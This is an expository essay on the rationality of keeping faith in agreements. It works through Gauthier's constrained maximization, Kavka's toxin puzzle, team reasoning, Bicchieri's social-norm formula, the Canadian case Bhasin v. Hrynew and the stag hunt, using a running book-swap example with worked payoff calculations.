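Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that the imaginary choice is a device for testing whether a disposition is rational. Gauthier doesn't suppose that people literally choose their characters. Finally, Gauthier claims that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition, so it is rational for Anna to post her book even though she already has Ben's. Kuhn (2016) notes in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that some game theorists have since disputed whether the prisoner's dilemma is a suitable tool for moral theory, but Gauthier's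 argument also faces objections even if the dilemma is suitable.

### When people can only partly read each other

Gauthier calls real people "translucent" rather than transparent or opaque, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but often get them wrong. To see how much accuracy his argument needs, he scales the payoffs so that defecting alone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and cooperating alone 0.

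Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer mistakes them for honest and loses out. As before, r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Everyone starts from 1/3, the payoff for mutual defection. A constrained maximizer gains a further 1/3 whenever she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, and she loses 1/3 whenever a cheat fools her. Her expected payoff is

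1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2/3 whenever they fool a constrained one, so they can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The first is larger than the second when rp > (1 − r)q + 2rq. The right-hand side simplifies to (r + 1)q, so the condition is

p/q > (r + 1)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers (r = 1/2), they do better than straightforward maximizers only if p/q is more than 3, meaning that they recognise each other more than three times as often as straightforward maximizers fool them. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a constrained maximizer can expect a payoff of about 0.43 and a straightforward maximizer 0.40. If q rises to 0.3, the straightforward maximizer does better, with 0.43 against 0.42.

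The book swap is a little more favourable because Anna loses less to a cheat, relative to what she gains from an honest partner. The same steps give p/q > (1 + 3r)/2r.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed, with Gauthier's payoffs | p/q must exceed, in the book swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 6.5 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Honesty becomes more advantageous as it becomes more common. When p is more than twice q, constrained maximizers do better than cheats only if their share of the population, r, is greater than q/(p − q). With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that share is a third. A person would do better by being honest when the share is above a third and by cheating when it is below.

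Gauthier accepted this, writing that in "a world of Fooles" an agent would not gain by being a constrained maximizer. He thought real people are honest and readable enough for an agent to gain by it, but he supported this with informal remarks, not measurements. Sugden sees some tension between Gauthier's theory, which describes perfect reasoners in an abstract game, and his guesses about real people.

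### Whether it is rational to act on a disposition worth having

Even if Anna benefits from being disposed to keep faith, it may not follow that she acts rationally when she posts the book. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a robber threatening a man to make him open his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so the threats stop working. Taking the drug was rational, but nobody would call what he does under its influence rational. Gauthier needs a reason to think keeping faith is different, but according to Haji, he only asserts that rational dispositions lead to rational choices.

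Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle sharpens the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scan will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, and the rules forbid tricks such as hypnosis or a side bet that would give you a reason to drink.

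You know tonight that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million dollars or not, and that drinking will then only make you ill. Kavka concluded that you can't intend to drink, because you can't intend to do something that you know you will have no reason to do. If he is right, a clear-sighted, self-interested Anna can't intend to post her book after Ben's arrives, even though she would like to have that intention.

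Zenzinger draws on the philosopher Richmond Campbell to raise a similar problem for dispositions. Suppose Ben can see Anna's disposition and posts his book because she is a constrained maximizer. If she can change her disposition afterwards, it is in her interest to do so, and Ben can foresee this. Gauthier's argument therefore works only if dispositions are hard to change and it is rational to make them so.

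The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a kind of rationality he called resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and sticks to it because it was the best plan when they made it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them, but McClennen thought a fully rational Ulysses could have kept to his plan without the rope. Someone who can't do this must spend resources on binding themselves or turn down good bargains, and so does worse by their own standards. Haji reports that McClennen, in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, agrees with Gauthier that transparent straightforward maximizers would choose to become constrained maximizers.

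Gauthier later gave a more precise test, on which it is rational to carry out a plan if you can still expect to do better by carrying it out than if you had never adopted it. If Anna posts her book, she ends up with 3. If she had never meant to post it, a discerning Ben would have kept his, and she would have got 1. So it is rational for her to post. It is also rational to drink Kavka's toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But it would not be rational to drink a deadly toxin, or to carry out a costly threat that has failed to deter anyone, because you would end up worse off than if you had never made the plan. In 1986 Gauthier had thought it could be rational to carry out failed threats, and Kavka doubted that he could consistently give this up while keeping his view of agreements.

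The obvious reply is that Anna can get 5. Ben's book is already in front of her, so it is unclear why she should compare 3 with the 1 she would have got if he had never trusted her. Someone who thinks a rational agent considers only the options still open will find Gauthier's comparison irrelevant, while someone who judges whole plans will find it decisive. Haji observes that each kind of maximizer considers the other irrational, and concludes that people may sometimes have to act either immorally or irrationally.

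This disagreement is partly about who should be called "rational". Hobbes's Foole can admit that resolute people end up richer and still insist that keeping an agreement is a mistake when a breach would pay. But it is odd to call that a mistake when people who can be relied on to keep their agreements do better than people who can't.

### Whether dispositions are readable

Ken Binmore rejects Gauthier's argument at an earlier stage. He objects to what he calls the "transparent disposition fallacy", which is to assume that people can commit themselves in advance to behaving in a certain way and can convince others that they have done so. He doubts both assumptions, particularly the second. If looking honest led to good bargains, cheats would have every reason to learn to look honest.

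If Anna and others like her can't tell honest correspondents from dishonest ones and trust them all, p and q are both 1, so their ratio is 1. The inequality requires a ratio above 2 even when almost everyone is honest. Anna and Ben know each other only by letter, so their swap is probably a poor case for Gauthier. Neighbours would be a better one, because they have more evidence of each other's character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may also be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public. Gauthier replied to sceptics that accuracy isn't fixed, because constrained maximizers have good reason to become better judges of character. But cheats have just as much reason to get better at deceiving them.

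Complete transparency can leave the outcome undetermined. If Anna will post only if Ben would, and Ben will post only if Anna would, their policies are satisfied whether both post or both keep. The philosopher Peter Danielson dealt with this by writing the policies as computer programs that could read each other. His version of constrained maximization cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect.

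But Danielson also wrote a program for what he called reciprocal cooperation, which cooperates only with players who would defect if it defected. It does as well as constrained maximization against the players just mentioned, and better against unconditional cooperators, because it exploits them. If payoffs decide which disposition is rational, a rational person would apparently cheat anyone too trusting to retaliate. That would not be good faith, which Anna would owe to a naive Ben as much as to a shrewd one.

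Haji thinks that Anna has no need to become a constrained maximizer if Ben can see what she will actually do and will match it. Even a straightforward maximizer will then post her book, because posting gets her 3 and keeping it gets her 1. This argument works when the two post at the same time, but not when Ben goes first, because once his book has arrived, nothing Anna does can affect whether he posted it. A straightforward maximizer would then keep hers, and if she were transparent, Ben would have foreseen this and never posted his. A different disposition would therefore still help in the Foole's case, where the other party goes first.

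Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines Gauthier's calculation to allow for accidental exploitation, but argues that it still doesn't show what Gauthier wanted. Gauthier has each person choose a disposition while taking other people's as fixed. Franssen argues that this fits a single rational person joining a population of rule-followers. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing, so no one can take the others' dispositions as fixed. He finds that two rational people who meet will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

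Under Gauthier's payoffs, if Anna and Ben each choose a disposition, both choosing constrained maximization is an equilibrium as long as p is at least 2q. But for any q above zero, both choosing straightforward maximization is also an equilibrium, since whoever became honest alone would only risk being exploited. The choice of disposition then looks less like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the other person chooses. Gauthier can explain why an honest community lasts, but it is harder for him to explain how rational people who all start out like the Foole would form one.

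### Choosing as if everyone will know

The computer scientist Paul Christiano has proposed a rule for individual decisions that aims at much the same result. He weighs an act's consequences as usual, but also pretends that choosing it would make everyone, including people who dealt with him earlier, know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to break a promise, he also considers that the other person would have known he would break it, and so might never have relied on him. Anna would compare posting her book, which brings her 3, with a world in which Ben knew she would keep it, which brings her 1. She would post hers even if Ben's had already arrived.

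Christiano doesn't believe that his choices change the past, but he thinks that pretending they do is a good approximation of how people actually come to trust each other. People judge him by how he has treated them before, his reputation, their dealings with similar people and what they can read of his character. Each of these gives him a reason to behave well, and together they account for everything people expect of him.

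One of these reasons depends on a theory of choice that philosophers still dispute. If people who resemble Christiano tend to decide as he does, his good conduct is evidence that they will treat him well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between replicas, who are bound to make the same move. If Anna and Ben were only similar and made the same move with probability c, Anna's expected payoff would be 3c if she posted her book and 5 − 4c if she kept it. Posting has the higher expected payoff when c is above 5/7. Critics reply that Anna's choice doesn't cause Ben's, so she does better by keeping her book whatever he does.

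Christiano also has a reply to the knave that doesn't depend on replicas. He argues that a breach with a 5 per cent chance of discovery isn't far safer than one with a 50 per cent chance, because people treat a breach that was unlikely to come to light as much stronger evidence of bad character. They have fewer chances to see how someone behaves in such cases, and they need a bigger penalty to deter such breaches. If the penalty is ten times as large when the chance of discovery is a tenth as large, the expected loss is the same. This would soften the detection condition for repeated dealing, which assumed a fixed loss. But people don't always know how unlikely they were to catch someone, and some penalties, such as the loss of a friendship, can't be made ten times as large. The argument also fails when the chance of discovery is zero, because the expected loss is then zero whatever the penalty.

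Christiano accepts that this extreme case is different, though he thinks it almost never arises. If a little dishonesty would serve him slightly better, he is still happy to be fully honest and accept the small loss for the sake of the people around him. Where self-interest falls short, then, he relies on goodwill, which the Foole doesn't have. The rule also doesn't require always keeping one's word. Christiano would sometimes lie to protect a secret when refusing to answer would give it away, and he weighs promises against other considerations.

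People may also trust someone less if they know that the person's honesty rests on a calculation. Suppose a patient in a city short of donor organs has to choose between two equally skilled surgeons. Neither would kill a patient to save several others. One finds the idea unthinkable, while the other believes that the risk of discovery and scandal would always be too great. Most patients would probably prefer the first, because the second might miscalculate or, worse, correctly conclude that a particular killing would never be discovered.

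If patients can tell the two apart, the second surgeon has a selfish reason to become more like the first. The same goes for Anna, who may get better bargains if she values honesty for its own sake. But the change has to be hard to undo, or others will suspect that a large enough temptation would undo it. And if she succeeds, she will no longer be posting the book out of self-interest, even though that was why she changed.

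### Asking what "we" should do

Gauthier's constrained maximizer already thinks about joint strategies. Other philosophers and economists have gone further and asked whether a group can reason about what to do without first working out what each member would do alone. The philosopher David Hodgson described the basic puzzle in 1967, and Sugden presents it as a football problem.

A player must pass the ball left or right while a teammate runs left or right to meet it, and they have no time to talk. They have a 10 per cent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 per cent if both go right, and zero if they split. Almost anyone can see that they should both go right. But suppose the first player asks, "What should I do, given what my teammate will do?" Right is best only if the teammate goes right, and the teammate has the same problem. Going left together is also an equilibrium, so individual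 reasoning can't rule it out, even though the players want exactly the same thing.

In Sugden's story, a coach tells both players to go right, and one of them complains that he has no reason to go right unless his teammate has one too. The coach, however, is answering the question "What should we do?" Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach developed this idea into a theory of team reasoning, in which each person works out which combination of acts would be best for the group, then does their own part in it. Anna and Ben would see that posting both books is the best combination for the two of them, and each would post.

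Gauthier thought that individual reasoning could solve the football problem with the added principle that players should aim for the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Sugden asks what entitles each player to expect the other to follow that principle, and thinks Gauthier should have applied constrained maximization here too. Sugden regards constrained maximization as a form of team reasoning in which the group picks its plan by imagining a fair bargain between its members instead of aiming at a single shared goal. Gauthier later stopped describing cooperation as a constraint on maximizing.

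Cooperation depends more on team reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma than on the football pitch. Once the first player is confident that the second will go right, it is in his own interest to go right too. But once Anna is confident that Ben will post, she would do better for herself by keeping her book, so to cooperate she has to go on thinking as part of a team.

Anna also has to consider that Ben may not think this way. Bacharach proposed that a team reasoner choose the plan that is best for the group, allowing for the chance that some members won't follow it. If the group's goal is the largest total payoff, Anna should post even if Ben is almost certain to cheat her, because her posting raises the total from 5 to 6 if he posts and from 2 to 5 if he keeps his book.

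If the goal is for both of them to gain, Anna should be more careful about posting. If Ben posts his book with probability w and otherwise keeps it, Anna can expect 3w from posting hers. That is more than the 1 she would get without cooperation only if w is above 1/3. This is close to Gauthier's approach, in which people do their part only when they have some assurance that others will do theirs.

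The theory also doesn't settle whether Anna should think of herself and Ben as a team. Bacharach treated this mainly as a matter of psychology, since people slip into thinking as "we" when a situation makes their common interest obvious. Two strangers who have only exchanged letters may or may not do this. If Anna doesn't, she can follow the Foole's reasoning and keep both books without making a logical mistake.

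## The case that good faith is a norm and not a strategy

Gauthier looked for a reason to keep faith that even the Foole would accept. A third group of writers doubts that people who keep faith usually have such a reason, or need one. In their view, Anna posts her book because people who agree to a swap are supposed to go through with it, and she may never ask whether doing so is in her interest.

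In 1977 the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used game theory to express part of this view, arguing that situations structured like the prisoner's dilemma tend to generate norms that solve them. If people who choose separately keep reaching a result they all dislike, a norm of cooperation backed by sanctions can get them to a better one. A common objection to such theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a norm's usefulness doesn't explain why people have it. Corruption can bring a society close to collapse without anyone rooting it out, and many existing norms are harmful or widely disliked.

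The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster distinguished norms from strategies more sharply. People who act strategically do whatever will bring about the result they want, so they act differently when the likely results change. People who follow a norm mostly do so without regard to results, and they feel guilt or shame at the thought of breaking it. If Elster is right, Anna may not care at all about the chance that Ben will catch her, even though that chance mattered so much in repeated dealing.

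Still, there are good reasons to try a selfish explanation first. People tend to describe their own motives flatteringly, as *Beyond Homo Economicus* points out, and a theory with one motive is simpler than a theory with several. The obvious selfish explanation of norms is that people follow them because they fear punishment.

### Why fear of punishment is not enough

Some rational-choice theorists, including Axelrod in 1986, equated a norm with a pattern of behaviour that people punish one another for breaking. But if Anna punishes Ben by writing to warn other collectors about him, she does the work and they get most of the benefit. Axelrod suggested a further norm of punishing people who fail to punish, but somebody then has to enforce that norm too. The strategies behind the folk theorem do give each player a selfish reason to punish, so this objection isn't decisive. They work only where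 players can see who has shirked, though, and people often keep to norms when almost nobody could catch them.

In the repeated book swap, punishment also looks the same as cheating, because the penalty for keeping a book is that the other person keeps one too. A stranger who saw Ben keep his book in April couldn't tell whether he was cheating Anna or punishing her for cheating him in March. To tell, the stranger would have to find out what Anna and Ben thought they owed each other.

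The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives an example in which behaviour alone would be even more misleading. In the early 1970s the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help, and who hunted alone and in secret so that they wouldn't have to share what they caught. Hiding from help makes sense only if you think that accepting it would put you under an obligation, yet anyone who only counted favours returned would have concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity.

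### Bicchieri's conditions

Bicchieri therefore defines norms by what people believe and prefer. Listing every torn page is a norm among collectors if enough of them know the rule and prefer to follow it as long as they believe two things. The first, which she calls an empirical expectation, is that enough other collectors list theirs. The second, a normative expectation, is that enough of the others expect them to list theirs too, and perhaps would punish them if they didn't.

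The beliefs aren't enough without the preference. Someone may know that everyone else cuts the cake into equal slices and expects them to do the same, and still take a bigger slice when the others are out of the room.

People can differ on what counts as "enough". One collector might keep listing torn pages after half the others have stopped, while another might give up after a couple of bad parcels. A norm can also exist when nobody follows it, as long as enough people would follow it if they thought others would.

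Bicchieri thinks some people meet others' expectations because they fear punishment, some because they want to please, and some because they accept that others are entitled to expect certain things of them. The first two motives depend on somebody finding out what Anna did or feeling its effects, so they give her little reason to mention a repaired binding that Ben will never notice. The claim that good faith is a norm and not a strategy is therefore most convincing when applied to people with the third motive. Bicchieri doesn't suppose that everyone has it, but she thinks a norm can survive in anonymous conditions only if a critical number of people do.

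Bicchieri also disagrees with Elster about guilt. Suppose a man's neighbours have lied to him for years but still expect him to tell them the truth. She thinks he would consider this expectation illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying to them. On her account, guilt comes from failing to meet an expectation we accept as fair, so guilt can't be what makes us accept the expectation. This seems right about guilt that a person would endorse on reflection, though people also feel guilty about breaking rules they no longer believe in.

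Bicchieri calls the refusal to kill a moral principle because most of us would keep to it even if everyone around us killed. But she counts rules of fairness and cooperation as social norms. In the encyclopedia's example, a large group of thieves moves into an honest town, and in time the townspeople stop expecting honesty from one another and see no reason to be honest themselves. If Anna's good faith is a social norm of this kind, it can survive a temptation to cheat, but it would not last if everyone around her cheated.

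A norm can also meet the conditions without being good. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one because each believes that the others approve of it and expect it of her. Her theory can explain why Anna feels bound to post her book, but showing that she ought to post it takes a separate argument.

### Putting a cost on a breach

Bicchieri offers a formula for how much a norm matters to a person. It starts with Anna's payoff in books, π, and subtracts a penalty if anyone has broken the norm:

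U = π − kL

L is the largest loss that one person's breach of the norm causes anyone else, compared with what they would have had if the person in breach had followed it. The number k, which is zero or greater, is Anna's own sensitivity to the norm. The norm here is to post your book if the other person posts theirs. Anna doesn't have to post hers if Ben keeps his, so if both keep their books, neither has broken the norm and both still get 1.

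If Ben posts and Anna keeps her book, he gets 0 instead of 3, so L is 3 and her payoff is 5 − 3k. By posting she would get 3. Posting is therefore her best reply to a Ben who posts when

3 > 5 − 3k, or k > 2/3.

The figure of 2/3 is the 2 that Anna would gain by cheating divided by the 3 that Ben would lose. If k is 1 for both of them, the table becomes:

| | Ben posts | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
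| **Anna posts** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Anna keeps** | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Keeping the book is no longer dominant. Each player now wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two equilibria, one in which both post and one in which both keep. The norm has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, where the players' main problem is to settle on the same equilibrium. *Social norms and cooperation* similarly shows, in a later model based on Bicchieri's definition, that people can cooperate in a single round without communication or sanctions if they care enough about complying with the norm.

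If Ben's book has already arrived, Anna knows that he has done his part, and any k above 2/3 is enough to make her post hers. This is the easiest case here, though it gave Hobbes and Gauthier the most trouble. With k above 2/3, Anna would post her book even if Ben were too trusting to retaliate, whereas Danielson's reciprocal cooperators would exploit such a person.

Simultaneous swaps are harder. Let w be the chance that Ben will post. Anna can expect 3w − 3k(1 − w) from posting and (5 − 3k)w + (1 − w) from keeping her book, so posting is at least as good when

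w ≥ (1 + 3k)/(6k − 1).

| Anna's sensitivity (k) | Her payoff if she keeps and Ben posts | Her payoff if she posts and Ben keeps | Lowest chance of Ben posting at which she should post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 3 | −2 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | −3 | 80% |
| 2 | −1 | −6 | 64% |
| 5 | −10 | −15 | 55% |

Even someone who cares a great deal about the norm needs to think that Ben will probably post. In her own example, Bicchieri says that a norm follower will cooperate if there is a better than even chance that the other player is one too, but her formula gives a higher figure. With her payoffs (4, 2, 1 and 0) and sensitivity (k = 2), the chance has to be at least 5/7. This minimum falls towards a half only as k grows without limit.

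The threshold is high because the penalty applies to the victim of a breach as well as to the culprit. Bicchieri assumes that people who are sensitive to a norm hate being cheated as well as cheating others, and this resentment makes them more cautious. If Anna minded only her own breaches, a k of 1 would lead her to post at even odds.

This matters because people often underestimate one another. In the early 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes reported that every landlord interviewed in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords were. If collectors were equally pessimistic about each other, the formula implies that none of them would post, however much they cared about the norm, because each would lack an assurance that the others could truthfully have given.

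The formula also fits good faith imperfectly, because it penalises a breach but never forbids one. With k at 1, Anna would keep her book if she gained 4 by doing so and Ben lost 3. And because the penalty depends on the loss, she would face none for a lie that did Ben no harm, although it would still be deceit. Elster could fairly call this a strategy with a penalty added. Bicchieri answers that she is offering a "rational reconstruction", which is meant to predict how people's behaviour changes with their beliefs, not to describe their thoughts. She thinks people often follow norms automatically and notice their reasons only when someone lets them down.

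### Good faith where the contract runs out

Contract law shows that a norm of good faith can cover what a list of promises can't. In the United States, every contract under the Uniform Commercial Code, which all fifty states have enacted, carries an obligation of good faith "in its performance and enforcement" (Nebraska Legislature, *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 1-304*). The drafters originally defined good faith as "honesty in fact". According to CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1*, only merchants selling goods also had to observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. Later amendments extended this requirement to almost everyone the Code covers.

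Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, describes good faith as a subjective test with objective tests added. People must believe they are acting properly, but that belief isn't enough. To apply the standard of fair dealing, a judge must ask what people in the trade regard as fair, which is close to asking about Bicchieri's two expectations.

Suppose a supplier halfway through a contract realises that the customer has no time to find anyone else, and demands a higher price. The customer agrees because its factory would otherwise stop. The Code lets people change a sales contract without giving anything new in return, but CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2* explain that a change extorted without a legitimate commercial reason breaches the duty of good faith and has no effect. The parties don't have to foresee this tactic and write a clause against it.

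The American duty of good faith doesn't cover bargaining before the contract. CALI's *Good Faith* gives the example of a buyer who says, "I won't pay a penny more than $5,000", but would pay twice that. Courts have so far avoided deciding whether such a buyer is dishonest. The norm seems to apply once people have started to rely on an agreement, and to allow some bluffing before that.

The leading Canadian case is the Supreme Court's *Bhasin v. Hrynew* (2014). Harish Bhasin sold education savings plans for a company called Can-Am. His three-year contract renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice. Larry Hrynew, a rival dealer, wanted Bhasin's profitable niche and pressed Can-Am to merge Bhasin's business with his own. Can-Am then appointed Hrynew to audit its dealers, including Bhasin, and falsely told Bhasin that Hrynew had a duty to keep his records confidential. It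 also told the securities regulator about plans for Bhasin to work for Hrynew's agency. When Bhasin asked whether the merger was a "done deal", Can-Am answered evasively. Bhasin refused to let Hrynew see his records, and in May 2001 Can-Am gave notice that it would not renew his contract. Most of Bhasin's sales agents went to work for Hrynew.

Can-Am had the right not to renew, and it gave the notice that the contract required. The court still awarded Bhasin $87,000, the value of the business he had lost, because the company had deceived him. Justice Thomas Cromwell held that parties to any contract must not lie or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to its performance. The court later relied on this ruling when it decided in favour of Mr. Callow, the snow-clearing contractor. McCarthy Tétrault's *Supreme Court of Canada rules on the scope of the duty* notes that the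 court added in that case that even silence can sometimes be misleading.

Cromwell treated honesty as one part of a wider principle, and the older cases he cites show how the rest of it applies when a contract has no term that deals with a problem. In one, the parties to a sale of land forgot to say who would apply for planning permission. Only the seller could legally do it, so the seller had to make a reasonable effort. In another, a seller who regretted his bargain relied on a clause that let him withdraw if he was "unable or unwilling" to clear up a defect in his title. The defect was his wife's legal interest in the property, and he hadn't tried to get her to give it up, so the court wouldn't let him use the clause to get out of the sale.

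Good faith in this sense is compatible with considerable self-interest. Cromwell accepted that people in business may sometimes cause each other losses, even on purpose, while legitimately pursuing their own advantage. He required "appropriate regard" for the other side's interests in the contract, which is much less than putting them first. In 2021 the same court ruled, in a dispute between Vancouver's regional waste authority and a haulage company, that a party with discretion under a contract must use it reasonably. The company lost, although the authority's decision about where to send its waste had cut the company's profits.

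*Bhasin* also bears on Posner's theory that good faith is a guess at what the parties would have agreed to. Cromwell held that the duty of honesty applies whatever the parties intended, and that they may relax it in some contexts but can't exclude it. This duty looks more like a norm than a term of the bargain. But he added that hardly anyone would want to sign a contract that allowed the other side to lie, so Posner could reply that the two approaches nearly always lead to the same result.

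The law can't settle why people act in good faith. Cromwell warned judges not to use good faith as an excuse to examine people's motives, so a company that is honest only because it fears a lawsuit has done all that the law requires. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent. Bhasin had to prove what Can-Am had told him and what it had told the regulator, and he got his final judgment more than thirteen years after the notice. A collector whose partner had hidden a torn page wouldn't get as far as a judgment. If people are reliably honest even when a breach would be this small and hard to prove, fear of the courts can't be the main reason.

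### Whether the norm only changes the payoffs

Ken Binmore would say that Bicchieri hasn't solved the prisoner's dilemma at all. She has replaced it with an easier game.

His argument depends on what economists mean by a payoff. In the standard modern theory, payoffs summarise what a person would choose. If Ben posts his book, Anna's payoff is 5 for keeping hers and 3 for posting it, which means that she would keep hers if she knew he had posted his. If he keeps his, her payoffs are 1 and 0, which means that she would also keep hers if she knew that. Since she would keep her book in either case, she will keep it when she doesn't know what he has done. So if Anna posts her book, we must have written down the wrong numbers. On this view, a rational person cannot, by definition, cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma.

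Binmore is right about a payoff table that already includes everything Anna cares about, and Bicchieri agrees. She says the norm transforms the game for those who follow it, while others still play the original one.

But an outsider watching the swap knows what the books are worth and doesn't have the table that includes Anna's feelings about the norm, so the outsider has to work out what she will do. Bicchieri points out that money and other material payoffs don't settle this, because people with different motives rank the same four outcomes differently. A selfish person most wants to keep her own book while the other person posts theirs. A norm follower most wants both to post, and so does someone Bicchieri calls benevolent, who cares about the other player's welfare as well as her own.

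If payoffs only summarise choices, the norm follower and the benevolent person look the same whenever they both post. To distinguish them, Bicchieri suggests a test in which each is told that the other player will choose next and must do the opposite, so they can only cheat or be cheated. If the loss isn't too large, the benevolent person should prefer to be cheated, but the norm follower may see no reason to put up with it. In her formula, the penalty is 3k in both cases, so a norm follower is always 5 better off cheating than being cheated.

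Binmore's definition also makes it impossible to refute the claim that rational people defect. If payoffs are whatever makes sense of people's choices, no experiment could show that people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because their cooperation would prove that they were playing a different game. The claim therefore doesn't help us predict whether Anna will post her book. When the payoffs are material, "people in this position will cheat" is a prediction that can be wrong.

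Bicchieri's theory could become just as empty if she were free to choose a new k whenever someone behaved unexpectedly. To avoid this, a researcher would have to estimate a person's k from one set of choices, then change only the person's beliefs about others and see whether that person's behaviour changes as predicted. Experimenters have since measured such beliefs directly. Separating a person's k from the setting is harder, because Bicchieri thinks that small cues in a situation can determine whether a norm comes to mind.

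Counting people's moral motives doesn't necessarily remove a prisoner's dilemma, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the players' goals don't have to be selfish. Suppose that Anna and Ben are both collecting for children's libraries, and each cares only about the children in their own town. Each would still do better by keeping both books, but if both tried to, both towns would be worse off than after an honest swap. Bicchieri's norm would help them where generosity didn't, because it makes breaking the agreement less desirable in itself, whatever the books are for.

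Gauthier kept the payoffs and tried to change how Anna reasons, whereas Bicchieri changes what Anna wants. Bicchieri's approach makes it easier to explain why an honest person keeps faith with a stranger, but it offers no argument that would persuade a dishonest one, because the Foole's k is zero and nothing in the theory gives the Foole a reason to wish it were higher.

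## The case that many supposed prisoner's dilemmas are other games

Bicchieri's norm turned the single book swap into a game in which each collector wants to do whatever the other does. Several philosophers and game theorists think people are often in such a game even without a norm. If they are right, the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation look harder than it usually is, and makes people who don't cooperate look worse.

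### Three games in a rowboat

Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses a rowboat to show that a small change can turn one game into another. Two men sit one behind the other, each with a pair of oars, and each has to decide whether to row home across the lake to a hot dinner. Each would row alone if he had to, and would also rather row if the other is rowing, because they will get home sooner. Skyrms calls this game the prisoner's delight.

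If the two men sit side by side with one oar each, the game is a stag hunt. A man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so he should row only if the other does. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma version, each man has a pair of oars again, but there is no longer a dinner to get to and both are very tired. They would both rather get home than camp on the shore, but each prefers to rest whatever the other does.

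| What one man gets | Prisoner's delight | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both row | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| He rows alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He rests while the other rows | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both rest | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A rower who rests on his oars looks much the same whichever game he is playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, he would rest even if he knew the other rower was going to row. In the stag hunt, he rests because he doubts that the other will row, and he would row if someone could reassure him.

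The stag hunt takes its name from a passage by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a deer only if every man stays at his post, but one may be tempted away by a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) makes a hare worth 3, a share of the deer 4, and hunting deer alone 0. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Hunting deer has the higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join in. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, would hunt hare, which is why game theorists call hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium. In any stag hunt, not cooperating is risk-dominant when T + P is greater than R + S.

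### The monthly swap as a stag hunt

Suppose that Anna and Ben swap books every month, and each chooses at the outset either to use the grim trigger or to keep every book. With a continuation probability of 0.75, they can expect the arrangement to last four months. If both use the grim trigger, each gets 3 a month, or 12 in all. If both keep every book, each gets 1 a month, or 4 in all. If Anna uses the grim trigger and Ben keeps every book, she gets 0 in the first month and 1 in each of the other three, a total of 3. Ben gets 5 in the first month and 1 in each of the other three, a total of 8.

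| | Ben uses the grim trigger | Ben keeps every book |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna uses the grim trigger** | 12, 12 | 3, 8 |
| **Anna keeps every book** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

Keeping every book is no longer dominant. It is still the better plan against someone who does the same, earning 4 rather than 3, but the grim trigger is the better plan against another grim trigger, earning 12 rather than 8. If these are the only two plans available, the repeated swap is a stag hunt.

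Let x be the chance that Ben uses the grim trigger. Anna should use it too when

12x + 3(1 − x) ≥ 8x + 4(1 − x), or x ≥ 1/5.

So she should begin by posting if she thinks Ben is at least 20 per cent likely to cooperate. The threshold is this low because a cheat can fool her only once. She would lose 1 in total by trusting a cheat, compared with 4 by distrusting someone who would have cooperated.

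For other continuation probabilities δ above 1/2, Anna should cooperate if the chance that Ben will cooperate is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). This threshold is 50 per cent when δ is 0.6 and about 6 per cent when δ is 0.9. Honest swaps become possible in equilibrium when δ reaches 1/2, but Anna would then have to be certain that Ben would cooperate. Cooperation is risk-dominant only when δ is above 0.6.

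Unlike the test for the grim trigger, this condition includes how much Anna loses by cooperating with a cheat. Let ℓ be that loss, P − S, divided by R − P. In the book swap ℓ is 1/2. If she lost a further 4 by posting a book to a cheat, ℓ would be 5/2. Honest swaps would still be an equilibrium whenever δ was at least 1/2, but with δ at 0.75 she would need to think Ben at least 56 per cent likely to cooperate, rather than 20 per cent.

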